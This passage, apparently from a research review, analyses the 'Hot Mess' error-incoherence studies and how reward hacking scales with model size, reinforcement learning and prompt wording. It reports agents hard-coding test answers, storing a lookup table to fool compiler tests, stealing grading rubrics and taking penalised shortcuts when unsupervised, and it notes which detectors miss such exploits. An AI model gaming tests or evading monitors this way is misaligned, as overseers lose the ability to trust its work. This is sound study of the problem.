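Error-incoherence also depends on how finely the evaluator labels the outcomes. Model B's four wrong programs might be four different exploits, such as a lookup table and an object that equals everything. If the evaluator labels them all "exploit", model B has the same error-incoherence as model A, 0.2. So a model can exploit the grader on every failed attempt and still look inconsistent if the evaluator labels each method separately.

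### The Hot Mess study

Interest in this measure began with a blog post in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the common assumption that a very intelligent AI would also pursue its goals very consistently. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth and are still, in the post's phrase, "a hot mess". The evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

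In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured models' errors instead of relying on opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On MMLU and GPQA, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so "variance" on these tests includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

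Their firmest result is that error-incoherence rose on every task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were longer and shorter than the median. On GPQA the two groups had similar accuracy, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget through the provider's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

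Averaging also helps. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected from theory. Averaging is much less useful for agents whose actions can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the length result comes from the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support nearly any of them. Long attempts would then produce more scattered answers no matter who made them. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about language models in particular, but long tasks outside the laboratory probably have the same property, so the prediction of scattered errors could still hold.

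Nobody has established the mechanism. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests that a model may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have badly calibrated values. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the rise with length. It proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the decision to see whether the error goes away, but reports no results.

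### What happens with size

The results for model size are much weaker. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about each question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest.

Bias and variance both shrank with model size on all the questions. Bias shrank at a similar rate throughout, but variance shrank more slowly on the hard questions. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.2. Error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to 0.33 if variance falls to 0.1, but rises to 0.67 if variance falls only to 0.4, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance in both cases.

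Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth. RobertM also thinks Qwen3's upward slopes look like noise. Hägele and colleagues themselves call the relationship between error-incoherence and model size inconsistent, and they found that reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than parameter count.

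The way the researchers scored unreadable answers may also have affected the trend. When some Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models failed to give a readable answer, the researchers scored the response as an equal probability on every option, which gives an error of 0.75 when there are four options. A model that failed this way on every attempt would get the same error each time, all of it bias, and would count as perfectly consistent. If small models failed this way more often, the scoring would make larger ones look less consistent. It can't explain the Qwen3 result, because those models always gave readable answers.

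#### A network that imitates an optimiser

The effect of size is clearest in an experiment on tiny networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions. Given a position, the network output the optimiser's next step as a string of digits. They then ran each network from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, using its own predictions to determine each new position.

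Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that as models get larger, they learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

That interpretation needs some care because the variance here comes from different starting points, whereas on MMLU it comes from repeated attempts at one question. The networks used greedy decoding, so a network that started twice from the same point would follow the same path. RobertM adds that a small network misses the target because it lacks the ability to follow the path, not because it is aiming somewhere else. David Johnston replied that he still saw the faster fall in bias as some evidence that models learn the right target first, though he left open how strong that evidence was.

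### From random errors to accidents

Hägele and colleagues build an argument about future AI on these results:

1. Longer reasoning and longer series of actions make a model's errors more random.
2. Making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors less random.
3. People will give more capable models longer and harder tasks.
4. The failures of capable models on those tasks will therefore be mostly random.
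5. Random failures don't add up to the pursuit of any stable goal, so they will resemble industrial accidents.

"The Hot Mess of AI" gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The paper concludes that researchers should worry relatively less about a model consistently pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have, and relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training objectives.

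They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and very few of all possible such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM objects that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them without trouble. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and replied that this was the point, since developers have to work for every useful property. If so, rarity gives no reason to think that consistency will take more work than any other useful property, and the argument has to rest on the experiments.

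On the second premise, Sohl-Dickstein replied that more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of the paper's three settings, the opinion survey and the tiny imitation optimisers. Results were mixed in the third, the only one that measured real language models. The weaker wording of the premise, that size does not reliably help, still fits all three.

The step from random errors to accidents is more doubtful. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model makes very few errors, and nearly all its error is random, but RobertM doesn't find that reassuring about what the model will pursue. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because if the model did pursue a wrong goal, it would not do so for long, and its copies would not all pursue the same one. That seems right if the measurements cover the situations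 that matter. RobertM also worries about a model that behaves well during testing and pursues its own goal later. This would be bias, as Sohl-Dickstein says, because the model consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted, but the tests would not detect it.

Variation can also be part of a good strategy, so varied behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no goal. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best players of some games choose at random, as anyone must in rock-paper-scissors to avoid being predictable. This objection doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

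Some of the dispute was about the word "coherence", which most people take to mean having consistent aims. In a comment under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The authors later revised their summary, which now refers throughout to incoherence in errors. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for parts of the original, calling them sloppy.

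Other kinds of consistency need not follow the same trend. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preference for an option rises each time the option improves. With reasoning off, preference rose at every step in 25.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini, and 41.3% for the full-size model. Size alone didn't predict consistency there either, although the smallest model was the least consistent.

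### Does the measure only follow accuracy?

A more serious problem with the second premise is that error-incoherence tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model uses the same exploit on a question with probability w and otherwise answers correctly. Its error is 2w, its squared bias is 2w² and its variance is 2w(1 − w). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − w, which is how often it is right. Model A scores 0.2 because it is right 20% of the time. A better model that used the same exploit on only 20% of its attempts would score 0.8, although its failures would be just as uniform.

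Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more extreme version of this in the main Hot Mess results, which use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the Hot Mess study's own code:

| How the nine answers fell | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1 |
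| Four correct, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each option | 0.94 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

Under the logarithmic version of the incoherence measure, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score. This version averages the logarithms of the probabilities across attempts, and an attempt that picks one option gives the others a probability of almost zero. The average therefore puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, almost no bias is left, and every error counts as variance.

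Over a set of questions, the error-incoherence score is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer to that question, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, suppose a weak model and a strong model each answer two questions ten times. The weak model gives the same wrong answer to the first question every time and gets the second right eight times, so it scores 2/12, or about 0.17. The strong model gets the first right every time and the second right nine times, so it scores 1/1. The strong model's score is six times as high, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

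Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: the entropy of the answers, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt departs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same was true on GPQA.

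The two sets of results are compatible, because a large model can vary less overall while most of its few remaining errors are occasional slips. But a rise in error-incoherence can't show that failures have changed in kind, because greater accuracy would have raised it anyway. None of the five measures looks only at wrong answers, and one that did would be more useful here. An example is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree, which is 1 for model A and 0.25 for model B. It would stay the same if both models became more accurate without changing how they fail.

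The criticism does not undermine the result about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longer, which should have lowered error-incoherence, but it rose.

In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on examples of reward hacking was among the least consistent models in the study. When asked about unintended goals, it described a plan to assert dominance in one answer and denied having any hidden goals in another. Training a model on exploits evidently doesn't guarantee that it will scheme consistently. But the same training also cut its score on a school mathematics test from 94% to 74%, so some of the inconsistency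 may come from general damage to the model's abilities.

### When the objective is flawed

Hägele and colleagues partly grant the main objection to the accident argument. They divide bias into two gaps, the first between what the model does and what its training objective rewards, and the second between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would come to dominate the error, because variance and the first gap both shrink towards zero as models become more capable.

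Suppose a small model's error consists of 0.5 from variance, 0.3 from failing to meet the objective and 0.2 from a flaw in the objective. If a larger model cuts the first two by 90%, they fall to 0.05 and 0.03. The flaw still contributes 0.2, because training rewards the model for following the flawed objective. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, drops from 0.5 to 0.18, the reverse of the trend on the hardest questions. In a reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein makes the same exception for a model trained directly toward the wrong goal.

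The tasks in the study were unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. A multiple-choice question offers little to exploit. On SWE-bench, the researchers measured error by the unit tests that a program failed, so an exploit that passed them all would have counted as zero error. Model A would likewise score 100% on any test suite its exploit could pass. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench and found many tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that wrote such a solution every time would be measured as consistently wrong.

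Even with a perfect measure of the true reward, some exploits would not look like bias. A model that exploits a task on 10% of attempts and solves it honestly on the rest has an error-incoherence of 0.9, so its exploit would look like a random error. In the METR setting where o3 hacked about 80% of attempts, the exploit would have appeared mostly as bias if it had been the same each time. A flawed objective therefore has to lead to a high exploit rate on a task before it produces the consistent errors that Hägele and colleagues worry about. Their experiments did not measure how that rate changes as models grow.

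## How exploiting changes with model scale

Developers usually try ideas on small models before they train large ones. If exploiting starts suddenly at some size, they can miss it in those trials. If it grows steadily, they can anticipate it. Exploiting may also decrease with scale if stronger models do more tasks honestly. Experiments on language models have found both increases and decreases, partly because researchers counted different things. The best evidence for sudden changes is older and comes from much simpler networks.

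### The car that stopped merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks on four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in a traffic model, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward.

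In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those, the drop was sudden and the network's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition.

One of the four involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. In an invented example with 20 cars, if all of them travel at 22 metres per second after a merge, the average speed is 22. If two cars stay stopped on the ramp and the other 18 travel at 25, the average is 22.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though two cars never complete their journeys.

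In the epidemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resist restrictions imposed before any illness is visible. How bad the failure is depends on how much political cost should count, so it is a weaker example than the stranded drivers.

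The other cases show that larger networks can also improve the true reward, or lower it gradually. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. The true reward, which was based on cost, fell without any abrupt change in behaviour. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true reward. However, some networks exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

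A second Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward did not fall as networks got larger, but with longer training it rose and then fell. A proxy can therefore seem safe when one measure of scale increases and still fail when another does.

### Real jumps and apparent ones

A standard objection to claims of "emergent abilities" in language models is that a pass-or-fail measure can make steady progress look sudden. This could happen with an exploit that takes ten steps, all of which must go right, if a model's chance of getting each step right improves steadily with size.

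| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The count of completed exploits would stay near zero until the chance of getting each step right reached about 80%, and then climb steeply, while the average number of correct steps would rise evenly from five to nine. A partly completed exploit earns nothing, so the sudden change in consequences is real. The objection still applies to the idea that no measurement could have given warning.

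This objection applies less to the traffic result, because journey time is an average that can take any value, with no pass mark to create a jump. The behaviour itself also changed, from merging to not merging.

A gradual improvement in skill can cause such a switch. Suppose merging earns a proxy reward of 22 at every network size, while stopping earns 20 in the smallest network and 0.5 more with each doubling in size. Training favours merging until the fourth doubling, where the two strategies tie, and favours stopping after that. The journey time therefore jumps even though skill improves gradually.

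This can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues found that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the transition, whereas in the invented case it would only start to climb. A rapid rise suggests that smaller networks were missing a strategy that would already have earned them more proxy reward. Luck partly determines whether training finds a strategy, so the share of repeated runs that find it might rise over a range of sizes near the transition.

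The number of model sizes tested also limits how sharp a jump researchers can establish. For a related benchmark, Pan and colleagues labelled between 10 and 23 networks in each of five cases. If the sizes were evenly spaced, each network was roughly 1.2 to 2.8 times as large as the one before it. That spacing can rule out a slow change across the whole range, but not a gradual change within about a doubling in size. The 14-billion-parameter coding model with three planted flaws was one of only three sizes compared.

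A jump in exploiting can also come from how the tasks are built. Thaman gave 13 language models chains of one to seven steps, in which each step needed the previous step's output. Exploiting stayed low for short chains and rose sharply at length five. Thaman calls this a phase transition, but the task design causes it. In every family of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm its own work. The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five of 65 chains.

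### Two benchmarks that disagree

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and hidden tests that combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets of tests.

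Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, passed more of the hidden tests, which the models never see. The hidden-test gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, was therefore smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues call it the reward hacking gap and conclude that less capable models tend to hack more.

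Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. In one version a single test requires a wrong answer, and in another two tests contradict each other. They told models to follow the specification, report faulty tests and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

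GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. More capable models generally passed more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of parameter count, because MMLU scores and coding results measure ability, which also depends on data, training methods and the time a model spends reasoning. But differences in ability alone can't explain why one measure falls as ability increases and the other rises.

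### One hundred tasks, counted two ways

An invented example shows how both results could be right. A weak model and a strong model each attempt the same 100 coding tasks. A program passes the hidden tests if and only if it is correct.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 85 |
| Accidental passes | 38 | 2 |
| Exploits | 2 | 8 |
| **Total passing the visible tests** | **90** | **95** |
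| Hidden-test gap | 40 points | 10 points |
| Exploits per unsolved task | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The hidden-test gap is four times as large for the weak model as for the strong model, but the strong model has 13 times as many exploits per unsolved task. The two measures rank the models differently because accidental passes make up 38 points of the weak model's gap and only 2 points of the strong model's.

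The gap is the more useful measure for a developer who wants to know whether a passing program works, because 40 of the weak model's 90 passes are false, compared with 10 of the strong model's 95. The rate per unsolved task shows what the model does when it can't solve a problem. SpecBench measures the gap, while ImpossibleBench comes closer to measuring the rate per unsolved task because it makes every task unsolvable.

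#### What fills the gap

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that most of the gap on SpecBench isn't exploitation. One agent did write an extreme exploit when asked for a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. The exploit scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The agent had earlier written a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but the search program that managed its attempts kept the version with the higher visible score.

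Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code for separate features, and the pieces failed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking in that case. Weaker models produced more failures of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside the benchmark, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. They treat this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in supervised work. But the compiler was not developed against SpecBench's tests, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from exploiting them. A simpler explanation is that its developers had tested it only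 on valid programs. This case is a good reason not to treat a hidden-test gap as a rate of exploitation.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, found the same problem in a small model. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable flaw, including tests that cover too little. Qwen 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, missed many of the exploits but scored well on this type, because its honest code often failed on unusual inputs that the tests didn't include. The benchmark counted those bugs as successful hacks. Similar accidents accounted for many of the apparent hacks when EleutherAI trained larger Qwen models with reinforcement learning.

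Stronger models seem to produce a different mix of failures. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems and gave them access to the test files. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers read these programs and judged seven to be reward hacks, three to be partial solutions that relied on shortcuts, and four to be honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Fourteen programs are too few to give a reliable proportion, and the problems differ from EleutherAI's, but exploits clearly accounted for a large part of the gap between visible and hidden test results.

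#### What each measure leaves out

A copied answer does not widen the hidden-test gap, because it passes the hidden tests too. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If stronger models are better at finding such answers, their hidden-test gap could shrink even as they exploit more.

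ImpossibleBench counts only passes, so a weak model that tries to exploit a test and fails gets the same score as one that tried honestly. Gabor and colleagues saw such failed attempts, in which Claude hard-coded answers to a few of the tests and still failed others. Some of the increase in measured exploiting among more capable models on ImpossibleBench may therefore come from greater skill at exploiting tests rather than greater willingness to do it.

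Gabor and colleagues also question whether every pass on an impossible task is bad. A model that corrects a faulty test has broken its instructions, but many users would welcome the correction. In nine of their own problems, the tests either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of the nine. Yet GPT-5 almost never exploited the impossible versions of problems from the same collection when it had a full set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code a correct answer than a wrong one, but did not test this.

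### When a fixed benchmark becomes easier

Counting exploits per 100 tasks can also be misleading. Suppose both models in the invented example exploited 4% of the tasks they couldn't solve. The weak model, with 50 unsolved tasks, would produce two exploits, and the strong model, with 15, would produce an average of 0.6. The strong model's rate per 100 tasks would be 70% lower, even though both models were equally likely to exploit a task they couldn't solve.

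This complicates a trend that Gabor and colleagues found among Anthropic's reasoning models, in which more capable models exploited less. They ran ten models in the same agent program, including Claude models from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5. Exploiting showed no significant trend with release date. The researchers also could not rule out that the exploiting by Anthropic's reasoning models had moved to harder tasks outside their benchmark.

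Thaman tested this more directly by making the tasks harder without adding shortcuts. The hard versions had more data, tighter time and memory limits, and extra checks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
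| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance. A zero exploit rate on standard tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a model does on harder ones.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as public models. Rogero quotes its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode task set, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had a rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Because the tasks and the definition of an attempt differ, the two figures don't show a sudden change between versions, but they do show that a single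 rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

Task difficulty also confounds the rate per unsolved task. The strong model's 15 unsolved tasks are probably harder than most of the weak model's 50, and models exploit more often on harder tasks, so part of the difference between 4% and 53% could come from task difficulty. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that neither model solves.

Hidden-test gaps are also larger for longer programs. On SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. However, length explained only a fifth of the variation, and longer programs also leave more room for honest mistakes.

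### Reinforcement learning at a fixed size

Reinforcement learning can change a model's exploit rate without changing its parameter count. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases (95% CI 0.1 to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same size and pretraining, did so in 13.9% (95% CI 10.0 to 18.5%), and its rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

R1-Zero solved 81% of the tasks and V3 solved 78%, so ability probably doesn't explain the difference in exploiting. But Thaman describes the comparison as observational, because everything after pretraining differs. V3 learned mainly from supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The supervised examples may have taught V3 restraint that R1-Zero never learned. If so, reinforcement learning would explain only part of the difference.

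Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on reasoning text generated by other reasoning models. On average, rates rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings, which resemble the tasks developers commonly use for this training.

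These increases are much smaller than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero, probably in part because they start from a higher baseline. A rate that starts at 20% has far less room to multiply than one that starts at 0.6%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that take little skill, so models could already use them before the training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model exploit tasks at a high rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of Thaman's standard tasks, about 88%, but Opus exploited none of them and o3 exploited 11.8%. Both models were trained extensively after pretraining, so what developers reward and penalise in that training probably matters as much as the amount.

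#### Four sizes with the same training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same training to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using text versions of small puzzles from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). After reinforcement learning, all four sizes had a gap between proxy and true reward on the two puzzles whose proxy was flawed. Before it, all four had scored near the minimum, with no comparable gap.

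In one of these puzzles, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single tile, which looks like a broken model stuck in a loop but earns reward. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this behaviour earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, while completing laps can earn a true reward of about 50.

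The Boat Race result is less damning than it looks, because stepping back and forth earned no more proxy reward than doing the task properly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle, earned a proxy reward of 24. Training settled on the first strategy that worked, and switching to laps would have gained a larger model little proxy reward.

The prompts also didn't mention the goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that such tests can seem unfair to an agent judged on a measure it doesn't observe. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9 to 22, so some of the original failure came from the missing instruction.

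In the other puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut runs through a penalised area, but the proxy reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The smaller models' true reward stayed near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. At 14 billion, the rewards rose to about 40 and 25, and the model still took the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrower at 14 billion, though by these rounded figures it is 15 at both sizes. They ran out of budget before the 14-billion-parameter runs had settled, so the final gap could be different.

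The smallest model already used the exploits, so these results show no sudden switch like the one in the traffic simulation. Because the exploits were easy to find, any size threshold for using them would lie below 1.5 billion parameters.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried to make the models explore by adding a reward for entropy. The models kept using the same exploits when the reward's weight was 0.01, but at 0.1 training became unstable and they wrote incoherent text. Raising the weight replaced competent exploits with a degenerate failure, without any change in model size.

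#### More reasoning and more search

Longer reasoning has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six exploited more at high effort, though the margins of error overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models exploited most, or tied for most, with reasoning switched off.

More attempts at improving a program can also widen the difference between proxy and true results. In an earlier study appended to SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had three models repeatedly rewrite code for graphics processors. The proxy was the speed of the code on its own, and the true measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a proxy improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Like the hidden-test gap, this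 difference includes both exploits and honest changes that happened not to help.

The models did not change during those 100 steps. The search program kept whichever version scored best, so more steps gave it more chances to select a misleading one. Best-of-n sampling against a reward model fails the same way.

### Ability and willingness

A low exploit rate can mean that a model can't find the exploits, or that it finds them but doesn't use them. EleutherAI distinguished these cases by testing models with and without an explicit request to look for exploits. It first trained two Qwen 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types.

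When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without the request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate dropped below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but the smaller one was far more willing to use them. This difference has more to do with model family than with size, though comparing the unprompted rates by parameter count alone would suggest that larger models exploit less.

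Training on exploits mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, and seldom taught them new ones. The exceptions included replacing functionality with a fake version, which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed only after training.

The difficulty of an exploit therefore affects which models a benchmark can compare. Nearly every model can use an exploit that takes one line of code, so differences in the exploit rate mainly reflect willingness. If an exploit takes many steps, weak models score near zero even if they are willing to use it, and the rate will seem to rise with scale. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit range from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes its expected answers, so an average over all of them reflects both willingness and ability.

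Willingness to exploit also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the impossible contest problems with contradictory tests. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all of them, and GPT-5 exploited more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, and GPT-5's rate fell to 1%. o3 also exploited more than 85% under the loosest prompt, but its rate fell only to 33% under the strictest. Wording had much less effect on the larger software tasks from SWE-bench, where the same loosening raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

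On the contest problems, the change in wording had a larger effect on GPT-5 than the difference between any two model sizes had in the studies described here. Even models from the same family are hard to compare unless they receive the same prompt, and a rate measured under a strict prompt may not hold under a careless one.

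## Whether tools that catch degenerate output also catch exploits

Exploit rates vary so much with the task and the prompt that developers can't rely on a rate they measured once. They also need to catch exploits as they happen. Many developers already run inexpensive checks for loops, gibberish and collapse, and it would be convenient if the same checks worked for exploits. A short argument suggests that they won't:

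1. These tools respond to output that is statistically odd.
2. Degenerate output is odd.
3. Competent exploits look ordinary.
4. The tools will therefore catch degenerate output and miss exploits.

None of the premises is quite true, but the conclusion still holds for most tools that check one response at a time. Tools that compare a policy with a reference model can react strongly to an exploit, but also just as strongly to a harmless change.

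### What the tools measure

The simplest tools count repetition. One is the repeated-sequence test described earlier, which checks whether the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. Another measures the share of a response's two-token sequences that are distinct, which is high in normal prose and close to zero in a loop. Both depend on exact wording, so they miss a loop that repeats the same idea in different words.

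Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is exp(−a), where a is the average log probability of the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.01, it is 100. Gibberish usually has a very high perplexity.

Entropy drops when a model loops or its policy narrows, and rises sharply in some failed training runs. Response length is a cruder measure but often just as useful, since a looping model writes until it reaches the length limit and a collapsed policy may write almost nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for their own certainty during training and whose responses suddenly became much shorter around step 70.

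KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its reference model, but not in what direction. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that a policy can adopt a trick such as a sycophantic tone without raising the divergence much.

The survey also describes a newer measure, energy loss, which uses the size of the activations in the policy's last layer. A sharp drop in size suggests that the policy has stopped using the prompt and is filling in a template. A lookup table probably wouldn't cause such a drop, because the model has to copy the tests from its context to write the table.

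### Outliers inside a reward model

InfoRM is a reward model that can also serve as a detector. An ordinary reward model's activations contain many details that have little to do with what people prefer. InfoRM compresses each response into a shorter list of numbers, S, that should keep only what matters for preference. Its training maximises

```
I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)
```

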